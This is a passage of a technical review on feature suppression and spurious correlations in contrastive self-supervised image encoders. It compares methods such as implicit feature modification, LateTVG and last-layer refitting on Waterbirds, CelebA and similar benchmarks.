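One possible remedy is to make the images harder to tell apart. Lowering the temperature, τ, does this by concentrating training on the negatives most similar to the query. At τ = 0.5, training pushes away a negative with a similarity of 0.4 about twice as hard as one with a similarity of 0. At τ = 0.2 it pushes about seven times as hard, and at τ = 0.05 almost 3,000 times. Another method is to sample negatives that resemble the query.

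On Trifeature, both methods improved the features for shape and texture but worsened those for colour. With easy negatives, the pattern reversed. On STL-digits, easy negatives left the encoder worse at recognising the photographed objects than it was before training.

A second theorem by Robinson and colleagues explains the trade-off. If an image and all its negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. For example, if all the objects being compared are red, colour cannot distinguish them, so the encoder must use something else. Hard negatives resemble the query in the features that the encoder already uses, so training on them makes the encoder rely more on other features and less on those.

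The selection of images in a batch can therefore determine which features the model keeps. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) argues that the composition of the batch also determines which attribute an audio encoder learns at all. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) restates the theorem and attributes suppression to the uniformity term. To reduce suppression, it proposes unbalanced optimal transport, a less strict way of matching distributions.

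### Implicit feature modification

To avoid the trade-off, Robinson and colleagues developed implicit feature modification (IFM). It changes the encoded vectors instead of the images. Let v be the vector of the query, v⁺ that of its positive and v⁻ that of a negative. The algorithm replaces v⁺ with v⁺ − εv and each v⁻ with v⁻ + εv, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. Of all changes of size ε, these raise the loss most. Because v has length 1, the positive similarity falls by exactly ε and every negative similarity rises by ε:

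L_ε = −log [ exp((v·v⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((v·v⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σ exp((v·v⁻ + ε)/τ) ) ]

The network trains on the average of this loss and the ordinary one, so keeping the features it already uses still helps lower that average.

The earlier query has a positive at 0.8, negatives at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, and a temperature of 0.2. Setting ε = 0.1 lowers the positive's similarity to 0.7 and raises the negatives' to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive's share falls from 83.1% to 64.4%, and the loss rises from 0.185 to 0.440, so the average of the two losses is 0.31. A pair that the encoder had almost solved produces a sizeable gradient again, which can help the encoder learn additional features.

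The first theorem still applies after this change. With infinitely many negatives, the change adds the same constant, 2ε/τ, to the loss of every encoder, so encoders that suppress a feature remain optimal. Any benefit must therefore come from the limited number of negatives in real training.

In practice, IFM improved the features for colour, shape and texture together on Trifeature at all three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, it improved recognition of the photographed objects only slightly, without worsening recognition of the digits. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the linear-probe accuracy of MoCo v2 from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on ε.

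Robinson and colleagues also used chest CT scans from 9,180 people in a study of chronic lung disease. With ε = 0.1, the share of variance explained (R²) in one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615, while accuracy in grading one form of emphysema fell from 55.7% to 55.3%. None of these tests included a cue that predicted the label in training but not later, so they measure how rich the features are, not how robust they are when a correlation breaks.

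### The reply of Shi and colleagues

Robinson and colleagues concluded that contrastive learning does not reliably avoid shortcuts, but Shi and colleagues found that self-supervised encoders kept the harder cue. Shi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Robinson and colleagues not fitting the head used in testing on out-of-distribution data.

That explanation does not fit the experiments of Robinson and colleagues, because their data contained no spurious correlation for a head to learn. Trifeature contains 100 images of each of its 1,000 combinations of colour, shape and texture, so a head that learns to recognise shapes cannot use colour as a shortcut. In STL-digits, the digits are chosen at random. In both cases the head already learned from data in which the competing features were independent, which is what refitting on OOD data is meant to achieve.

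The reply does not affect the theorem either, because the theorem does not involve a head. If the output vectors have the same distribution for every shape, no head can do better than guessing the shape, whatever data it is trained on.

The two sets of results are compatible. The theorem proves that suppression is possible, and in the MNIST-CIFAR experiment three methods did not suppress the photograph completely. That test was also fairly easy, since the encoder only had to tell cars from planes. Shi and colleagues also altered the digit and the photograph independently before joining them, which made the digit a less reliable way of matching two views than an unaltered code would have been. Their experiment therefore does not show that contrastive encoders always keep the harder feature.

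### What the alterations remove

In practice, contrastive methods depend on augmentation to weaken the easiest cues. If the program scrambled the 20-bit code separately in each view, the code could no longer match them, and the encoder would have to use the picture. Recolouring does the same to the colour histogram. But an alteration weakens a cue whether it is useful or not:

| Alteration | Easy cue that it weakens | Useful information that may go with it |
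|---|---|---|
| Recolouring, conversion to grey | Overall colours | Plumage, flower colour, hair colour |
| Random cropping | Position and size of objects | Overall layout, small objects outside one crop |
| Blurring | Sharpness, fine texture | Feather patterns, fine structure in tissue |
| Horizontal flipping | Left-right direction | Side of the body in an X-ray |

Researchers adjust the alterations when they know which features they need. Robinson and colleagues left out recolouring and conversion to grey for Trifeature to preserve its colours, and Shi and colleagues did much the same for CdSprites. A general-purpose encoder has no single later task, so no one set of alterations suits every user. Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, arguing that hand-designed alterations do not work across all datasets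 and tasks.

The standard alterations also do little to remove background cues. Two crops of a duck on a lake will usually both contain water, but one of them may miss the duck. The water is then the more reliable cue for matching the crops, at least when few other photographs in the batch show similar water. Removing that cue would require changing the background while keeping the bird, so a program would first have to find the bird.

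### Which features are most stable

Recent theory describes more exactly how alterations determine what an encoder keeps. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, analyse an idealised method that rewards agreement between two views. To prevent collapse, it requires the encoder's r features to be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The stability of a feature f is then the average product of its values in the two views:

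λ = E[ f(view 1) · f(view 2) ]

A feature with a stability of 1 always has the same value across views, and one with a stability of 0 has uncorrelated values. Luthra and colleagues prove that an optimal encoder keeps the r most stable features, or combinations of them, as long as the rth is more stable than the next.

For example, an encoder trained on recoloured faces might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour. Suppose a feature is +1 for dark hair and −1 for fair hair, and recolouring reverses it in a quarter of all views, independently each time. Its stability is (1 − 2 × 0.25)², or 0.25. A feature for smiling that the alterations reverse in only 5% of views has a stability of 0.81, so an encoder that can keep only one of the two features keeps the one for smiling.

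How much of a label can be recovered depends on its overlap with the features that training keeps. The label is coded as +1 or −1, and η is its expected value given one view. The label's overlap with the j-th kept feature, βⱼ, is the average product of η and that feature. The recoverable part of the label is then B = β₁² + … + βᵣ². When a single view determines the label, B = 1 means that a linear head can recover it fully. If training keeps two features, with overlaps of 0.6 and 0.5, B is 0.61.

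This gives a stronger result for the random code than the theorem of Robinson and colleagues does. Every bit, and every product of several bits, has a stability of 1. An 11-bit code therefore provides 2,047 uncorrelated, perfectly stable features, one fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. A 20-bit code provides more than a million, so an optimal encoder of this idealised kind must leave out every property of the picture that the alterations change at all.

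Luthra and colleagues tested the theory on the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA. With a moderate number of features, recoverability came close to 1 for the best-preserved attributes, but the average over all 40 was lower. They also estimated the most stable features without the attribute labels and used them to predict how well each attribute would be preserved. The median error of these predictions was below 0.05 for encoders pre-trained on ImageNet. The tests used encoders trained by methods without negatives, such as VICReg, and the proofs assume perfect training.

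Stability does not depend on whether a feature is core or spurious. A background that appears in every crop can be more stable than the bird, in which case the theory predicts that the encoder will favour the background.

In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a different loss, which treats each image as a class made up of its two views and maximises the variation between classes relative to the variation within them. They prove that, under conditions similar to those of Luthra and colleagues, a linear head can exactly recover a chosen number of the most stable features. The guarantee would therefore cover a random code before a less stable bird shape.

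They also define suppression more broadly than Robinson and colleagues do. A feature counts as suppressed if a linear head cannot recover it perfectly, even if the encoder's output still contains it in another form.

In a simulation, Wu and colleagues gave each example 18 numbers, of which two carried the class and 16 were noise. In a single run, a classifier reached 85.3% accuracy using features from their method and 58.0% using features from SimCLR, compared with 50% for guessing. They then pre-trained encoders on images of white blood cells and fine-tuned them to distinguish one type of leukaemia from others. Of 24 new patients, their method classified 18 correctly and SimCLR classified 16 correctly.

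## Pre-training on data that already contain the spurious correlation

The experiments on feature suppression used features that varied independently of each other. Features in real photographs are seldom independent. For example, most ducks in any large collection will be on water, whether or not the photographs are labelled. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied encoders pre-trained on images that already contain such a correlation. They argue that the usual augmentations can lead an encoder to organise images by background even when every pairing of bird and background is equally common.

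### How augmentation links groups

If a tight crop of a duck on a lake misses the duck, it shows only the lake. A crop of a sparrow pasted onto the same lake can look identical, so cropping has made two groups with the same background indistinguishable.

Hamidieh and colleagues call this link connectivity. Roughly, it is the chance that augmentation makes images from two groups indistinguishable. More exactly, take an image x from one group and an image x′ from the other, and find the probability that augmentation produces x and x′ as two views of one original photograph. Connectivity is the average of this probability over all such pairs. There are four kinds:

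- α, the spurious connectivity, links groups that share only the spurious cue, such as ducks and sparrows on water.
- β, the invariant connectivity, links groups that share only the class, such as ducks on water and ducks on land.
- γ, the opposite connectivity, links groups that share neither.
- ρ links a group with itself.

(These definitions follow the paper's prose. The formula for its simplified model swaps α and β.)

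For Waterbirds, the links form a matrix:

| | Waterbird, water | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Landbird, land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | ρ | α | β | γ |
| Landbird, water | α | ρ | γ | β |
| Waterbird, land | β | γ | ρ | α |
| Landbird, land | γ | β | α | ρ |

Hamidieh and colleagues analyse a contrastive loss whose best solution depends only on this matrix. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a set of four values, one per group, that the matrix multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. An encoder with k features keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

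A feature for the background has the values (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying the first row of the matrix by these values gives ρ + α − β − γ, and the other rows give the same number with the matching sign. A feature for the bird has the values (1, −1, 1, −1). The two eigenvalues are therefore:

background: ρ + α − β − γ

bird: ρ + β − α − γ

The background has the larger eigenvalue whenever α is larger than β. Group sizes do not affect this result, because the calculation assumes four equal groups.

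With the illustrative values ρ = 0.56, α = 0.25, β = 0.11 and γ = 0.08, the eigenvalues are 0.62 for the background and 0.34 for the bird. Because the four values add up to 1, they can be read as the chances that the second view of a photograph falls in each group, given the group of the first. The two views then show the same background 81% of the time and different ones 19%, a difference of 0.62. They show the same kind of bird 67% of the time and different kinds 33%, a difference of 0.34. For features with values of 1 and −1, this difference is the stability that Luthra and colleagues use to predict what an encoder keeps.

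### What the head does with both features

An encoder with three features would keep the background, the bird and a constant. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier will then separate the images by background if α is larger than β. In this small model, however, whether it does so depends on which images it is trained on.

The encoder scales each feature by the square root of its eigenvalue. Suppose the head is trained only on waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, using the smallest weights that separate them by a fixed margin. Up to a constant, a waterbird on water then scores 0.62 + 0.34 = 0.96. A waterbird on land scores −0.62 + 0.34 = −0.28 and is misclassified as a landbird. If α and β were swapped, it would score +0.28 and be classified correctly. If the head is trained equally on all four groups, the background doesn't help, and the head can classify every image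 by the bird feature. A head trained this way would fail only if the encoder could represent just two features, the constant and the background.

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, had earlier used the same kind of matrix to explain how pre-training can help a classifier work on a second domain. They pre-trained encoders on unlabelled images from two domains, such as sketches and photographs, and then trained on labelled images from only one. In their model, a head trained only on sketches cannot use the difference between sketches and photographs, because its training data contain no photographs. It uses the class feature, which also works on photographs. The encoders' features still contained information about the domain. On DomainNet, a collection of the same kinds of object in several styles, a classifier could identify the domain from them with only 8% error.

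### Measured connectivity

To estimate connectivity on real images, Hamidieh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's features to tell pairs of groups apart, then tested them on heavily augmented images. The error rate is a proxy for connectivity, because a classifier cannot separate groups that augmentation has made indistinguishable. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used CMNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit correlates with its class, and a version of MetaShift, in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious cue is the indoor or outdoor setting.

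| Dataset | Spurious (α) | Invariant (β) | Opposite (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |

Spurious connectivity was higher than invariant connectivity on all four datasets, as the argument requires. But the error rate also depends on how hard the groups are to tell apart. Two kinds of bird resemble each other more than a lake resembles a forest, so the classifier would probably misclassify the birds more often than the backgrounds even without augmentation.

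The results also depend on the classifier. When Shen and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on DomainNet, the error was 32.9% for distinguishing two classes in the same domain and 27.4% for distinguishing two domains of the same class. With CLIP, the errors were 1.4% and 4.6%, reversing the order. Such measurements are therefore weak evidence of which of two links is stronger.

The measurements also don't predict which datasets encoders will do poorly on. Spurious connectivity is almost four times the invariant connectivity on CMNIST and only 1.2 times on MetaShift, yet Hamidieh and colleagues' encoders did far better on CMNIST. Connectivity was a better predictor within a single collection. Shen and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of DomainNet domains, ratios of connectivity explained most of the variation in accuracy on the new domain (R² = 0.78), after adjusting for how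 hard each domain was.

### Encoders trained from scratch

Hamidieh and colleagues pre-trained SimSiam encoders on five biased datasets, starting from random weights. The fifth dataset, Spurious CIFAR-10, has coloured lines drawn over the photographs, and the colour goes with the class. They then froze each encoder and fitted a linear head on balanced data. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with SimCLR and with supervised training on the same images:

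| Dataset | SimSiam, average | Supervised, average | SimSiam, worst group | SimCLR, worst group | Supervised, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.9% | 91.9% | 77.5% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| CMNIST | 82.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 81.7% | 94.9% |
| MetaShift | 55.8% | 89.8% | 42.3% | 45.5% | 83.5% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 75.1% | 89.9% | 43.4% | 36.5% | 79.6% |
| Waterbirds | 50.7% | 67.9% | 48.3% | 43.8% | 41.1% |

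The supervised encoder had higher worst-group accuracy on four of the five datasets, by as much as 41 points on MetaShift. These results mostly contradict the claim that encoders trained without labels are more robust. Hamidieh and colleagues call the comparison unfair because supervised pre-training needs labels, which is a fair point about the expense of labelling but doesn't change which encoder was more robust.

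Waterbirds is the exception, but SimSiam's 48.3% does not show robustness. Guessing between two kinds of bird gives 50%, and SimSiam's average was 50.7%. The head did about as well as guessing on every pairing of bird and background, whereas a head that relied on the background would have done well on the common pairings and very badly on the rare ones.

When Hamidieh and colleagues repeated their connectivity test on the SimSiam features, the classifier's error was 9.4% when telling backgrounds apart and 44.9% when telling birds apart on the same background. The encoder had kept the background and almost nothing about the bird. A balanced head could not use the background, so it had little information left for classifying the birds. Penalizing the head's weights raised worst-group accuracy by about 11 points on CelebA but changed it by at most 0.2 points on Waterbirds.

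This failure is in the encoder, but the correlation may not have caused it. The Waterbirds training set is very small for training an encoder from scratch, and a lake is easier to learn than the shape of a gull. Zhu, Liu and colleagues left Waterbirds out of a similar study, *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023), because self-supervised methods need more data.

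### Resampling the pre-training images

If the correlation caused the failure, removing it from the pre-training images should help. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this in three ways, each of which requires group labels. Balancing matches the group proportions of the validation data, downsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, and upsampling repeats images from the small groups. Worst-group accuracy with SimSiam was:

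| Dataset | Original | Balanced | Downsampled | Upsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| CMNIST | 80.7% | 72.0% | 70.1% | 75.4% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 45.1% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 24.1% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 51.3% | 48.8% | 48.0% |

Resampling helped a little on some datasets but did a lot of harm on CMNIST and Spurious CIFAR-10. Hamidieh and colleagues take this as support for their theory, in which balancing the groups does not change how augmentation affects an image. But resampling also reduces the variety of the data. The standard Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so downsampling every group to that size leaves 224 images. The encoder trained on them did no worse than the one trained on the full set, which is further evidence that neither had learned much about birds.

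Zhu and colleagues had more consistent results with a method that needs no group labels during pre-training. They noticed that SimCLR is slower to match the two views of an image that goes against the correlation, such as a photograph with an unusual type of noise for its class. Their method, LA-SSL, tracks how similar each image's two views have become and samples the slower images more often. An image with similarity s gets the weight

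h(s) = max(0, s* − c(s − s*))

where s* is a threshold taken from the low end of the similarities and c controls how strongly the method favours slow images. With invented values of s* = 0.6 and c = 2, an image at 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8 and one at 0.8 gets a weight of 0.2, so the method draws the first four times as often.

They tested LA-SSL on CIFAR-10 photographs with added corruption. In the training data, a set share of each class had one particular type of corruption, while the test data mixed the types at random. The table gives accuracy by that share:

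| Method | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.1% | 36.6% | 29.7% | 23.0% |
| SimCLR with LA-SSL | 48.0% | 40.5% | 31.6% | 24.2% |
| SimSiam | 21.2% | 17.7% | 15.5% | 13.5% |
| SimSiam with LA-SSL | 24.0% | 19.4% | 16.5% | 14.7% |
| DINO | 52.8% | 42.4% | 36.1% | 30.3% |
| DINO with LA-SSL | 54.7% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 32.9% |

LA-SSL improved results by one to four points in every case. These gains are much smaller than the 21 points of accuracy that SimCLR lost when the share of images with the correlation rose from 95% to 99.5%. Zhu and colleagues fitted the head on the same biased images, so the scores also reflect any bias in the head. On CelebA, the classifier still missed most blond men with LA-SSL, which raised their recall from 37.2% to 38.9%.

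With a stronger correlation, a few directions in the features also held more of the variation, and variation fell off faster across the rest. This makes it easier for a head to rely on the dominant cue. *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization* (2022) reports the same tendency and uses it to reduce bias. The method first pre-trains a deliberately biased encoder, with a penalty that strengthens the tendency so that the encoder picks up the spurious cues. This encoder can then help to train a less biased one.

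Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, propose choosing whole batches instead of single images. They treat one view of each image as a label that the other view must match. Background can help with the matching if it varies with the label. Their method uses a variational autoencoder to estimate hidden properties such as background, then fills each batch with images matched on a score computed from those properties. This makes the hidden properties roughly independent of the label. They prove that an encoder trained under exact independence has the lowest possible worst-case loss across all correlations between the hidden properties and the label. The proof assumes that each view contains enough information to recover both the label and the background, which is not true of a crop that shows only water.

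### LateTVG: pruning the late layers

Hamidieh and colleagues instead change how the encoder makes its views. An earlier version of their study, *Evaluating and Improving Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Spurious Correlations*, reported that the later layers of an encoder hold a disproportionate share of the spurious information. Their method, LateTVG (late-layer transformation-based view generation), disturbs those layers during pre-training:

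1. Augmentation makes two views of an image, as usual.
2. The first view goes through the ordinary encoder.
3. The second goes through a copy in which the method has pruned the late layers, setting their smallest weights to zero.
4. Training pulls the two outputs together, and the method updates the pruned copy as the encoder changes.

The encoder can match the views only with features that survive the pruning. Hamidieh and colleagues hope that this removes easy cues and makes the encoder learn harder ones. They also suggest that pruning makes a network forget rare examples first, which would raise the loss on those examples and give them more influence. The method uses no labels during pre-training. Worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

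| Dataset | SimCLR → with LateTVG | SimSiam → with LateTVG |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 76.7 → 82.2% | 77.5 → 83.1% |
| CMNIST | 81.7 → 83.8% | 80.7 → 83.1% |
| MetaShift | 45.5 → 59.3% | 42.3 → 79.6% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 36.5 → 40.4% | 43.4 → 61.4% |
| Waterbirds | 43.8 → 55.4% | 48.3 → 56.3% |

The largest gain, for SimSiam on MetaShift, cannot be right as printed. The paper gives a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% but an average accuracy of only 70.1% for the same entry, and a classifier's average cannot be lower than its worst-group accuracy. The five best pruning settings had a mean worst-group accuracy of 60.3% on MetaShift, with a standard deviation of one point, so none of them can have scored 79.6%. A gain of about 18 points is more plausible and would still be large.

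These scores also come from the pruning settings that work best for the worst group, and finding those settings requires group labels. Averaged over the five best settings, LateTVG's gain on Waterbirds shrinks from 8.0 points to 3.6, and its score on CMNIST is 3.5 points below that of ordinary SimSiam. With the best settings, LateTVG beat supervised pre-training on CelebA and Waterbirds but not on the other three datasets.

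It is less clear that LateTVG works by removing spurious information. On Waterbirds, the error in classifying birds from the features barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%. Hamidieh and colleagues also tested it on Hard ImageNet, 15 classes in which networks rely heavily on the surroundings. With the object greyed out, accuracy was 61.6% for ordinary SimSiam and between 50.7% and 59.5% for LateTVG, and they conclude that LateTVG relies less on the surroundings. But accuracy on intact photographs was lower by a similar amount, at 79.5% for SimSiam and between 68.4% and 78.0% for LateTVG. Greying out the object therefore lowered accuracy about equally, by 17.9 points for SimSiam and between 17.6 and 18.5 for LateTVG.

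### Why the synthetic results were better

In Shi and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR experiment, self-supervised encoders kept the harder cue and the supervised encoder lost it. Hamidieh and colleagues' results mostly point the other way, and differences in the data explain much of the disagreement.

Because Shi and colleagues altered the digit and the photograph separately before joining them, every view contained part of both. A crop of an ordinary photograph can miss the object altogether, and Shen and colleagues note that standard crops may keep as little as 8% of the image. The synthetic images therefore protected the core cue from the problem that spurious connectivity describes.

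The digit also predicted the label without exception, whereas Waterbirds contains exceptions from which a supervised encoder can learn about the birds.

The training objective also matters, but not consistently. SimSiam, the method Hamidieh and colleagues chose, scored less than half as much as SimCLR in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues with the correlation at 95%. In Hamidieh and colleagues' own experiments, however, SimCLR did no better than SimSiam on three of the five datasets, and on MNIST-CIFAR SimSiam was the best of the three self-supervised methods, with 87.8%.

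Both studies started from random weights, so initialisation does not explain any difference between them. Starting from random weights explains why these Waterbirds scores are so much lower than those in most other work, where the encoder was already trained on ImageNet. A SimSiam encoder pre-trained on ImageNet reached 79.3% in the same test.

### Crops that tie a background to an object

Cropping can also teach an encoder to associate a background with a particular object. If one crop of a photograph shows a black swan and the other shows only water, training pulls their features together. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues measured the extent of this effect on ImageNet in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023).

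An encoder could link water with swans because it learned a correlation from many photographs, or because it memorised a single photograph of a swan on that particular patch of water. To tell these apart, Meehan and colleagues trained two encoders on separate halves of the data. They took a crop from outside the annotated object in a training image, used each encoder to find the most similar images in a third, public set, and guessed the object from the labels of those images. They attributed a correct guess to correlation if both encoders led to it, and counted the image as memorised if only the encoder trained on that image did.

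In one photograph of a dam, the background crop included part of a concrete structure, and both encoders matched the crop to other dams. In a photograph of another dam, the crop contained only water. The encoder trained on that photograph matched the crop to dams, while the encoder trained without it matched the crop to sea turtles and submarines.

With VICReg, which matches views without negatives, nearly 95% of the guesses were right on the 1% of images where the test was most confident. After 1,000 passes through the data, the test classed more than 15% of the training images as memorised. Allowing up to 5% for chance, Meehan and colleagues conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10%. On the fifth of the images where the test was most confident, the difference in accuracy between the two encoders grew from under 10 percentage points after 250 passes to over 30 after 1,000. Using more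 training images hardly changed the difference.

The usual check for over-fitting, comparing a linear probe's accuracy on training and test images, did not reveal the problem. The objective again made a large difference. VICReg and the related Barlow Twins memorised the most, while SimCLR and BYOL memorised the least. Every self-supervised method except BYOL memorised more than supervised training did.

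A memorised link between one patch of water and one swan mainly threatens privacy because, unlike the correlations, it does not carry over to new photographs. The supervised encoder learned the correlations as well. Most of these measurements also used the output of the projection head, which users normally discard. The features before the head showed much less memorisation, although Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training images from them.

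### Changing the background between views

If cropping makes the background more consistent across views than the bird, one remedy is to give each view a different background. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) does this with an image generator. One program finds the object in each training photograph and another traces its outline. The generator then creates four new backgrounds for the object, and a check discards images in which the object is no longer recognisable. Contrastive training uses two of these variants as the matching pair, so the two views show the same object against different backgrounds.

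For Waterbirds, two of the four backgrounds show water and two show land. After the method picks one variant, only one of the other three has the same type of background. The two views therefore agree on water or land a third of the time and disagree two-thirds of the time, which gives the background a stability of −1/3 before any other alteration. Encoding water or land would make the views harder to match. In connectivity terms, the method strengthens β and weakens α.

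After this stage, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder with labels, using GroupDRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives more weight to whichever groups have the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO alone | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Balanced head retraining (DFR) | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
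| Yadav and colleagues | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The MetaShift result is the most impressive, though the best earlier method in the comparison reached 78.3% and scores varied by about two points between runs. The test photographs showed cats and dogs on shelves, a setting absent from training, so the score is not comparable with those of Hamidieh and colleagues. NICO++ also tested the classifier in new settings. It learned to tell foxes from wolves on grass, rock, water and roads, and was then tested on autumn scenes and dim light, which Yadav and colleagues kept out of the instructions to the generator. On Waterbirds and NICO++, the method did not beat retraining the head on balanced data by more than the variation between runs.

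Much of the success also comes from other parts of the procedure. The encoder started from ImageNet weights, and the fine-tuning used group labels. When Yadav and colleagues left out the contrastive stage, which pairs the variants, but kept the generated images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 89.6%. Using the same learning rate for every layer during fine-tuning had a larger effect, lowering it to 85.8%.

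## ImageNet encoders applied to birds, faces, satellite images and X-rays

Hamidieh and colleagues pre-trained their encoders on the biased images. Most practitioners instead download an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet and train it further on the biased task. Such an encoder may already have features for birds or hair that the biased data would not have taught it. That would not settle whether the finished classifier uses those features, or whether pre-training without labels helps.

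### Refitting the head

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) refits only the model's head on held-out images balanced across the groups, so it can show how much of an error comes from the head. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues use the validation set, which has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background, so each balanced sample has 133 images from each group, or 532 in all. The encoder, an ImageNet ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the biased data, gives 2,048 features per image.

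When there are more features than images, a logistic regression could separate the sample using accidental patterns. An L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values, counters this by setting many weights to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues split the validation set in half to choose the penalty's strength, then refit on the whole set.

They also found that a Waterbirds network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In an invented example where a positive score means "waterbird", a water background adds 3 and a land background subtracts 3, while a waterbird adds 2 and a landbird subtracts 2. A waterbird on land then scores −1 and is misclassified as a landbird. If refitting, which leaves the encoder unchanged, reduces the size of the background's contribution to 0.5 and raises the bird's to 3, the same image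 scores 2.5 and is classified correctly.

The table compares DFR with ordinary training and with GroupDRO, which reweights the groups during training:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

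DFR lowers average accuracy by about four points, because background and gender help classify images in the common groups. It matches GroupDRO but requires group labels only for the validation images, while GroupDRO also requires them for the training images.

Refitting the head does not correct every preference. When shape and texture conflicted, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 21.4% of images by shape. Refitting its head on images with altered textures raised this share to only 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for the network trained entirely on such images.

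### Cues that survive refitting

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some malignant validation and test images. Accuracy by group was:

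| Group | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The group that started with the lowest accuracy gained 21 points. Worst-group accuracy, as usually defined, rose by only 13 points, to 77.7%, because a different group became the worst.

The patches may not have caused the original errors, since before refitting the network did equally badly on malignant images with and without them. Benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training, so the first head may have favoured "benign". After refitting, accuracy was higher on patched images in both classes, possibly because only the malignant images had pasted patches and the new head could tell these from real ones.

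Le and colleagues also used heat maps to see which parts of an image each feature responded to. Some features responded to the patch and others to the lesion. A third kind responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. The refitted head kept some of these mixed features, even though it set 96% of its weights to zero. Heat maps are imprecise, as Le and colleagues acknowledge, but the finding points to a limit of DFR, since a linear head can change how much a feature counts but not what it responds to.

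### What training on the biased task adds

Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to compare encoders on four image datasets. Besides Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images of FMoW, they included CXR-14, a collection of chest X-rays in which the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, which is part of the treatment, so the drain is a spurious cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for CXR-14:

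| Dataset | Ordinary training | After refitting | GroupDRO | GroupDRO, after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMoW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| CXR-14 (AUC) | 68.8% | 71.6% | – | – |

The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Izmailov and colleagues compute it separately for sick patients with and without a drain and report the lower value.

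After the head is refitted, ordinary training and GroupDRO differ by at most two points on the three datasets where both are possible. GroupDRO therefore seems to help mainly by finding a better head. Refitting that head adds nothing on Waterbirds and little on CelebA. Changing weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also affects accuracy mostly through the head. On CelebA, training without weight decay gives the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards.

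The FMoW and CXR-14 results have to be interpreted differently. FMoW's groups are regions of the world, and the images used for refitting are more recent than the training images, so refitting also adapts the head to later years. CXR-14 has no healthy patients with a drain, so its groups can't be balanced. Izmailov and colleagues instead refitted the CXR-14 head on all the validation images, which means the small gain is not evidence about balanced refitting.

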